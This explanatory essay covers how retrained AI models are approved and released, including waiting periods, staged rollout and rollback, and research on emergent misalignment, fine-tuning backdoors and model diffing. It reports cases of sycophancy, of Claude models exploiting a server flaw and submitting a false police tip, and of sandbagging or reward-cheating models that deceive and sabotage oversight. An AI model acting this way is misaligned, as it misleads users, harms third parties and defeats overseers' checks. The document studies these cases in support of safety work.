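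The best reply is that partial retesting would have the same gap and others. If the developer had tested only snowy runways after adding the snow pictures, it would also have missed a decline at night. This justifies running the whole set of tests after retraining, but the developer still has to look for new tests. A team with a fixed budget may learn more by spending some of it on unfamiliar situations than by having people re-mark thousands of routine answers.

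### A waiting period before a model builds its successor

Under a stronger form of this view, a new model cannot be approved until the developer shows that it is safe enough, which may never happen. In frontier AI, some current proposals concern using a model to build the next one. This is called recursive self-improvement when the cycle continues from model to model. An error in approving one model could then affect many later ones.

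Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined possible legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to help build a more advanced one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

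Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei has said the period could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company has also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January, while it improves security and alignment.

Under the waiting period, a new model counts as unproven however well its predecessor behaved. But a fixed wait does not by itself require the developer to prove anything. Unless the agency intervenes, the developer may use the model when the wait ends, regardless of what the developer has learned about it.

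The value of the wait therefore depends on what people can learn during it. METR's investigation of AI-assisted research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Two weeks is long enough for many automated tests but not for an outside study of that kind.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the wait would not slow development by much either. It adds the rule to a published model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait postpones it by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

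Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that development needs to stop rather than slow down. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days.

A defender of the waiting period can answer that total delay is the wrong measure. Evaluators who find a serious fault on day 40 may keep it from influencing the next model, even if the waiting period delays superintelligence by only a few months. This answer assumes the evaluators can recognise the fault and somebody has the power to stop the developer from using the model.

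### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

Other parts of Amodei's plan would create such a power. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests with government authority to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing. Unlike a fixed wait, these thresholds would require more than the passage of time.

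Some politicians want to apply this burden to models already in use. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI withdraw GPT-6 Astra unless it could guarantee the model's safety and monitor it effectively. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, now and in the future.

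Some of those demands are harder to meet than others. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe in every situation, so requiring a literal guarantee would rule out every such model, including those already on sale. A developer can test whether it can turn off its own copies of a model, but it could hardly certify this for all future agents. A legislature that wants approval to be possible has to state what evidence would be enough, and for which uses.

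If Westover is right that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for the most capable models, a real burden of proof would amount to a ban on them until researchers find new methods. Häggström would accept that result. Representative Greg Casar wants a ban in any case, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

Amodei rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes that developers can build it safely. The last reason matters most here because the developer would have to show that it is true. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong.

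Withholding a model has disadvantages for the public as well as the company. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, wants government guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI, as part of a strategy to speed up AI's defensive and commercial uses. If a new model can find security holes in hospital software, delaying its release leaves those holes open for longer. But attackers could use the same model, so an approver might release it only to a few trusted defenders.

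Delaying a model can also set its developer back considerably. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months. A developer that delays when its competitors do not has a strong incentive to decide early that its evidence is sufficient. A law that applied to all its competitors would weaken that incentive, though only in the countries that adopted it.

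Anthropic's voluntary delay also shows how hard it is for outsiders to verify such a commitment. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and the company decides which research qualifies. Evaluators working inside the company, another part of Amodei's plan, could check the dates and exemptions if they had access to the training records.

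## The view that changes should be released in stages and reversed if they fail

A developer can repeat every test on a retrained model and still miss a fault that appears only when people use it. Supporters of staged release would therefore treat early use as part of the evidence. The approver accepts the new version provisionally and lets a few people use it first. If it does badly, the developer brings back the old version.

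Supporters of staged release argue that some bad versions will pass testing, whatever standard the approver applies. A test conversation may last ten minutes, while some users return to a chatbot every day for months and ask it things no tester thought of. The approver can still limit how many people a bad version reaches, and for how long, by releasing changes in stages and reversing those that fail.

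Suppose a pharmacy chain has an assistant that answers a million questions about medicines a day, and a new version recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers. If all customers get the new version at once, it gives 100 dangerous answers a day, or 500 in total if the company takes five days to react. If only 1% of customers get it, it gives about five in those five days.

### From silent running to full release

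The company can begin with silent running, often called shadow mode, in which the new version receives the same questions as the old one but customers see only the old version's answers. Pharmacists then read the cases in which the two versions recommend different doses.

Silent running can't show how a whole conversation with the new version would have gone, because a customer's second question depends on the first answer, which came from the old version. An agent that places orders is even harder to run this way, because a second agent working beside it would duplicate the first one's orders. The company therefore has to give the silent copy a simulated ordering system, which may behave differently from the real one.

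The company next releases the changed model to a small share of customers, say 1%. It should choose them at random, because volunteers might be younger or more patient than other customers, so a difference in complaints could come from the people instead of the model.

Before this stage begins, the company writes down what would end it. Customers complain about 1% of the old version's answers, so 10,000 answers should bring about 100 complaints. The company might decide to stop if the new version gets more than 130. A version no worse than the old one would exceed that limit less than 1% of the time, while a version with a complaint rate of 1.5% would exceed it about 95% of the time. A company that checks again every day gives a version that is no worse more chances to fail by bad luck, so it needs a slightly higher limit. One confirmed case of a dangerous dose might be enough to stop the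 release.

If nothing triggers the rule, the company widens the release to perhaps 10% of customers, then half, then all of them. If something triggers it, the company switches everyone back to the old version. The old version must still work and be able to read the current records. If the new version has spent a week saving customers' details in a different format, switching back may lose those details.

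### How much use it takes to see a rare harm

If each answer independently has a one in 10,000 chance of doing harm, the chance of seeing at least one case in 1,000 answers is:

1 − 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 9.5%

| Answers given | Chance of at least one harm | Average number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |

The pharmacy chain reaches 30,000 answers in three days with 1% of its customers, while a small hospital might need years. Rarer harms take proportionally longer to detect, which limits what any record of use can show.

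A stage long enough to reveal a harm will also tend to cause it, about three times on average in this example. Somebody also has to notice the harm, and if only one customer in ten reports a dangerous dose, the company needs 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of hearing about one. By then the assistant will have given about 30 dangerous doses.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying out staged approval by a regulator. Nolla Health sells an app that scores a patient's acne from photographs and chooses a treatment. Utah normally requires a licensed prescriber for this. But according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office and an industry's regulator can together adjust a rule for one AI product "for a limited, supervised period". The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla relief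 from some rules for 12 months, but no endorsement.

The stages below come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

| Patients | What physicians check | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription | Before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription | Weekly, afterwards |
| All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions | Monthly, afterwards |

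*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the final check as weekly. The difference matters because monthly checks could leave a new kind of error unseen for a month rather than a week.

Nolla must do more than reach the next number of patients to advance. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app's prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must never miss a "hard stop", a patient whom it should have sent to a physician instead. The state must then approve the move. Nolla must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

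The 95% requirement is a reasonable test for common errors. An app that agreed with physicians only 90% of the time would have about a 6% chance of matching them on at least 95 of the first 100 patients. The rule on hard stops is weaker than it looks, because the first 100 may include few patients who should not get the drug. If there were three, an app that misses one such patient in five would still catch all three about half the time.

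The last stage can also miss serious errors. Suppose the app serves 2,000 patients a month and makes a serious error with ten of them. A 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time.

This is acceptable mainly because the app can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The trial excludes patients who have severe acne, are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the company tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the trial started.

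The design has critics. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards needed to practise medicine alone. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected in a letter to the state in May, before the acne trial began, that human review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

Utah had already had this argument over Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The state's medical licensing board warned that the system would authorise refills without enough oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was approving every renewal in the first phase. That is a fair answer for the first phase, but Public Citizen's objection is about the later ones. The state kept the Doctronic trial but dropped two drugs from it. In the acne trial, a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

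Utah designed these stages for a new product. The first 500 patients provide evidence about the version that treated them, so if Nolla later retrains its model, a consistent approver would send it back to the first stage. This need not take much of physicians' time. Two physicians who each spent five minutes on 100 prescriptions would need about 17 hours altogether.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

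In April 2025, OpenAI released a bad update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, to all users, even though it was already testing updates on small groups. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful statements.

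OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of customers' feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The new version did well on the usual tests, including most of those for behaviour. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on similar groups of people, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impression against good results. It chose to release the version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

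The reversal went as follows:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the release, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of it.
- On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

The sycophantic version of GPT‑4o was in general use for about four days, in a service that had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Four days is very fast for a product recall, but restoring the old model could not undo anything that users had done on advice from the sycophantic version.

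The episode supports the claim that some faults appear only in use, since two days of general use revealed what the tests had missed. It also shows how a limited release can fail. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A test with ten times as many users would have given OpenAI even stronger evidence for the wrong conclusion. In its first account, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

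OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems such as deception block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates. Announcements help staged release because people who know a model has changed are more likely to report something odd.

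OpenAI had no release test that checked for sycophancy, although its own rules already discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, had a section on sycophancy.

### Waymo's freeways and recalls

An approver can also reverse part of a release. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

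Withdrawing permission only for freeways took the cars off the roads where they had gone wrong and left them running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. Stopping those rides too might have done harm, because some passengers would have switched to a more dangerous way of travelling. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

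Recalls are harder when every earlier version of the software has the same fault. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), Carscoops reports that one of the two recalls had no fix when Waymo announced it. If an operator has no safe version to restore, it has to restrict the vehicles, take them off the road or accept the risk until engineers find a repair.

### Four conditions

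Staged release depends on the harm being small, visible, prompt and reversible. The harm is small if the first few users can suffer it without disaster, visible if somebody notices it and connects it with the new version, and prompt if this happens before the release widens. It is reversible if going back to the old version stops the harm and someone can repair most of the damage already done.

A rash from an acne cream meets all four conditions fairly well. The patient usually notices it soon and can stop using the cream. The public noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but the A/B test did not detect it, and some of its effects on people may have been irreversible. A driverless car on a closed freeway is easy to see, but the first mistake could kill someone.

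### A false tip in Philadelphia

Harm from an AI agent can be much harder to see. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted in ways nobody intended on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run commands and finish the calculation, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Other models submitted forms or reached data that normally required a fee.

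On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One Philadelphia police page asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms, as The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports.

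Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police had not known about the tip and called the delay "unacceptable".

The harm was small, and Anthropic says that all the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. But this was partly luck, because the tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Had they believed it, they might have wasted weeks or questioned an innocent person, and a correction in October would have come too late to prevent that. The case also fails on visibility and promptness, because nobody at the police department had reason to suspect an AI model and Anthropic was not looking for false tips in July.

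Another Anthropic report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), suggests that finding such events takes a deliberate search. It covers four occasions on which Claude models got into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 records of model activity. It had missed a set of records, and discovered the fourth incident, from January, only in August. A rule that halted a release only after complaints would not have halted anything in January. After discovering the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

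These events happened during evaluations and internal use, so a release plan that begins with the first customer would not have covered them. OpenAI reviews a model before its own employees use it, which partly addresses this problem, but evaluations can happen even earlier.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. It also moved some public evaluations offline or ended them, but it did not withdraw a model. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* adds that the company's new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe actions stopped every reported case when Anthropic tested them. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the test doesn't show whether the tools would stop an unexpected one.

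### Changes that fail the conditions

Some changes are poor candidates for staged release even with good monitoring.

| Change | Condition it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a tumour classifier | Prompt | A missed tumour may come to light only months later |
| Updating a coding agent | Reversible | Its code stays in products after the old agent returns |
| Updating a route planner for drivers | Visible | A shortcut may jam only when most drivers take it |
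| Publishing a model's weights | Reversible | People keep their copies |
| Giving a learned controller charge of a reactor's emergency pumps | Small | The first failure could be an accident |

Developers can sometimes change the release so that it meets the conditions. If radiologists also read every scan in the first stage, they can find many of the classifier's misses within days. A developer can offer a model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. The pump controller can run with no power to act for as long as the plant's owner likes, although real emergencies may be too rare for anyone to learn much from the trial.

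Misuse is harder to fix with a staged release. Suppose 20 of a service's million users would use a more capable model to break into hospital computer systems. A release to a random 1% of users has about an 82% chance of reaching none of the 20. In that case the first stage would look safe, and the full release would give the model to all of them. The developer would have learned more by hiring skilled attackers to try the model before release.

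A model that detects when people are watching it could also pass a closely watched first stage, then behave differently once physicians or engineers check only one case in ten. Approvers who suspect this need a safeguard that stays in place as the release widens, such as limits on what the model can access.

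## Whether the effects of changing a learned model can be confined

The further the effects of a change spread through a model's behaviour, the more a developer has to retest and the more slowly it should release the new version. If retraining a runway detector on snowy pictures changed only its outputs on such pictures, the developer could compare the old and new versions on those alone, and a regulator could agree to that comparison years in advance. Adelard demands full revalidation because it expects that the effects may appear anywhere.

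### Regressions behind a rising average

Researchers who study classifiers also call regressions negative flips, and they measure how common they are with the negative flip rate:

negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all cases tested

Suppose an update raises a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 91%. On 1,000 test cases, the results might look like this:

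| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The negative flip rate is 4%. Accuracy rose by only one point, but 90 cases switched between right and wrong. Of the new version's 90 errors, 40 are in cases the old version got right, so staff who had learned where the old classifier tended to fail would not be looking there. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the rate would be 90% × 9%, or 8.1%, so a rate of 4% means they share some weak spots but far from all.

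Retraining a model can cause regressions even when its overall accuracy stays the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of ResNet-152, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but their classifications differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are regressions, the replacement copy would misclassify about one image in 19 that the original classified correctly.

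Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 cut the error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%, but 4.9% of the images went from being classified correctly to incorrectly, which is more than the net gain of 4.3 points. Starting training from the old version's weights did not prevent such regressions either.

The team also tested whether flips could be predicted. Flips were more common among images with uncertain predictions, but uncertainty did not clearly separate the images that flipped from the rest. *ELODI* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, reports that the new model makes some of these mistakes with high confidence.

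### Training the new version to keep the old right answers

Developers can train against regressions. Yan and colleagues propose focal distillation, which penalises the new network during training for giving different outputs from the old one. The penalty is six times as heavy on images that the old network classified correctly. When they retrained ResNet-18 this way, the negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, and the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

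The method did less well on larger changes. In one experiment, the new network was bigger and had more training data. The penalty cut regressions from 3.56% to 2.44%, but it also removed about a third of the upgrade's accuracy gain. In another, the new network had to learn 500 extra categories, and the penalty cut regressions only from 8.05% to 7.07%. Averaging the answers of 16 networks brought regressions down to 1.7% in the simple retraining case, but running them takes about 16 times as much computation. *ELODI* is designed to get a similar benefit from a single network.

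A developer can therefore partly confine the effects of changing a classifier, with little downside if the change is small. The penalty is harder to apply to a chatbot, because somebody has to judge which of the old answers were right. It also acts only on the examples in the training data, so it may do little to limit changes in behaviour that those examples do not cover.

### Safety lost through harmless fine-tuning

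Misreading a photograph is a kind of error that photograph sorters have always made, but fine-tuning a language model can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models that normally refused harmful requests. They used ordinary public datasets that teach a model to follow instructions, making one pass through each. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that got the worst score.

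| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

After fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from about 18 seriously harmful replies to about 105. A company that fine-tuned the model to write better summaries, and then tested only the summaries, would not have noticed such an increase. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected.

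Mixing examples of refusals into the training data only partly reduced the damage. For GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on Alpaca, the rate was 19.7% with 500 such examples added and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the original 5.5%. Higher learning rates (larger adjustments to the weights at each step) and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, so two developers with the same data could get quite different results.

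These models are old, and a developer who reran the refusal tests would have found the loss at once, which is a reason to repeat tests outside the area of the change. Repeating tests does not help against somebody who hides the damage on purpose. Qi and colleagues also trained a model on ordinary refusals and on harmful examples that all ended in the same three nonsense words. The model gave the worst kind of reply to 4.2% of plain harmful requests, but to 63.3% when the three words were added at the end.

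### From insecure code to malicious answers

In a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. Nothing in the data concerned harming people. Afterwards, the models' answers to questions on other subjects sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

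The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen beforehand.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. The educational framing changes the reason for writing the code but leaves the code insecure, so the affected models seem to have generalised from something like "give people bad code without telling them" rather than from the security holes themselves.

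Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect from bad advice. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they wrote sets of wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with matching sets of correct answers as controls. Only the wrong answers caused broad misalignment. One GPT-4o model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a developer is more likely to leave subtle errors in a dataset by accident.

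### Models in which the damage stayed narrow

Many models do not react this way to insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models twice each, with different random seeds. They gave the models 240 unfinished sentences to complete, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had another model score the endings from 0 to 10 for alignment. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy of the same model trained on secure code, to exclude the general damage that any fine-tuning can do. The table shows how much lower the models trained on insecure code scored.

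| Model | Weights | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4–120 billion | No effect | No effect |

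They also reproduced the original result in GPT-4o. Only two of the 12 open models were affected in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion weights. So narrow training often has narrow effects, at least on this measure, but this gives developers of large models little reassurance. Experiments on small models may also wrongly predict how large ones will behave.

Changing the dataset can also change the result completely. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found rates of 26.8% after narrow fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% on finance and 27.3% on sports, using prompts outside those subjects. The kind of misconduct varies too. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*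 (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the data. They conclude that the evidence for it is less robust than earlier papers claimed. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats emergent misalignment as a law of fine-tuning. But the finding also gives an approver reason for concern, because if trivial-looking details of a dataset decide whether a model becomes malicious, the developer will find it harder to say beforehand which updates are safe.

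The evidence from ordinary updates is also mixed. The minor Gemini upgrade caused few regressions in grading search results, but most of the decisions that changed after Usama and Qadir's narrow fine-tuning fell outside the declared area.

### Why the effect may spread

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those lists into simpler components called features. Each feature tends to become active for a recognisable kind of text, such as sarcasm or legal prose. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning, which researchers call model diffing:

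1. They ran both versions on the same prompts and calculated how much the average activity of each of 2.1 million features had changed.
2. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most.
3. They artificially raised each of these in the original model, to see whether it caused misconduct, and lowered the most promising ones in the fine-tuned models, to see whether that stopped it.

Ten features had a strong influence. The strongest was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". They think the model learned to imitate many characters, good and bad, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes bad advice more likely, and an easy way to do that is to make a bad character more active. But such a character also says other bad things, so the change spreads.

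Training on bad advice also weakens good behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature that is strongly active at the start of the assistant's reply. This feature lost more activity than any other after the training. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in a study of four open-weight models, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Raising single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. They traced the features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency.

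If this account is right, an engineer could not confine the effects of a change to the subject of the training data, but might still predict them from the features that the data is likely to strengthen. The account is not settled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* observes that rival explanations rest on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against one another. Rao and colleagues found that some previously reported internal signs do not consistently track misconduct during training.

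### Whether more training can undo it

Wang and colleagues repaired a misaligned GPT-4o by training it for 35 steps on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misconduct did not fully return to their original level. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, which suggests that the health advice had mainly suppressed the wider misalignment.

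Stopping training early can prevent much of the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model several times during training and looked for the last saved copy that was not significantly misaligned. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% in one run and all of it in the other by step 8 of 40. But the developer must already be measuring misalignment to choose the right copy. The fix can also fail under adversarial prompts, which made the early copy of Qwen3-235B behave much like the fully trained one.

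Rao and colleagues found that apparently rapid repair largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several remedies, three of which reduced misconduct but left some that could still be triggered, including by harmless prompts. A model that behaves well in tests after such a repair might still misbehave when a user happens to write a prompt that triggers it.

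A developer who finds an unwanted side effect therefore has good reason to restore the saved weights of the approved version, which brings back the old behaviour exactly. Trying to train the fault away would instead produce another new version with its own side effects.

### Can a comparison of internals give a warning?

A developer can run the comparison before release, and it may find changes that nobody wrote a test for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which extends the method to models with different designs, suggests that the comparison could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before the public received it, though nobody knows whether it would have.

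In the most encouraging result, Wang and colleagues mixed different amounts of bad data into an otherwise correct training set. With only 5% bad data, the toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active, while their behavioural test still detected no misalignment. In the mixtures they tried, misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. They also trained a model to cheat on programming tasks. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active, and the model showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests.

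A developer watching that feature would have received a useful warning, but the researchers found it by studying models they already knew were misaligned. When they ranked features without using the misalignment test, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were among the top 100. Someone would still have had to read the list and recognise which entries mattered. The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy case, with a conspicuous fault and short, narrow training.

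Later work has tried to forecast or detect changes in other ways:

- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict how well a model would score on particular alignment questions after narrow fine-tuning from its activations on those questions beforehand.
- *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) calculates a score from the change in a model's weights, using earlier harmful and harmless fine-tunes for reference. The score tracked harmful training even when the harmful examples came from a different collection.
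- *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) concerns a lighter kind of change, in which engineers adjust activations while the model runs and leave its weights alone. From the original model, its method could often predict the direction and order of the side effects but not their size. It was also worse at finding the largest effects than simply knowing which behaviours are generally sensitive.

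These are real predictions, although they concern narrow changes that researchers made for the purpose. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word, cites earlier researchers who consider such narrowly fine-tuned models unrealistically easy to detect. It also describes harder tests. In one, teams had to uncover a model's hidden tendency to exploit 52 biases in its training reward, and some failed after tens of hours of work. In another, auditors examined five models, two of which were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks, and classified only one of the five correctly.

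The tools also have technical weaknesses. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), points out that it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning caused a feature in the fine-tuned model, and that the features may not faithfully represent what the model computes. Comparing models before and after a major upgrade is even harder, because their activations may have different dimensions.

It is also unclear how much examining a model's internals helps in finding side effects. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences between their replies, and software grouped the ones that recurred. This did about as well as a method that ran the replies through a sparse autoencoder. A company that rents its model could use the simpler method, which needs only the outputs. *Automatically Finding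 and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) adds statistical checks to a similar comparison, because with many possible differences some will appear by chance. Both approaches can find a side effect only if the prompts happen to trigger it.

### Anthropic's internal monitors

Comparing outputs may become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) says that Anthropic's researchers increasingly worry that models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both upgrades weakened a check that people had used on the previous version.

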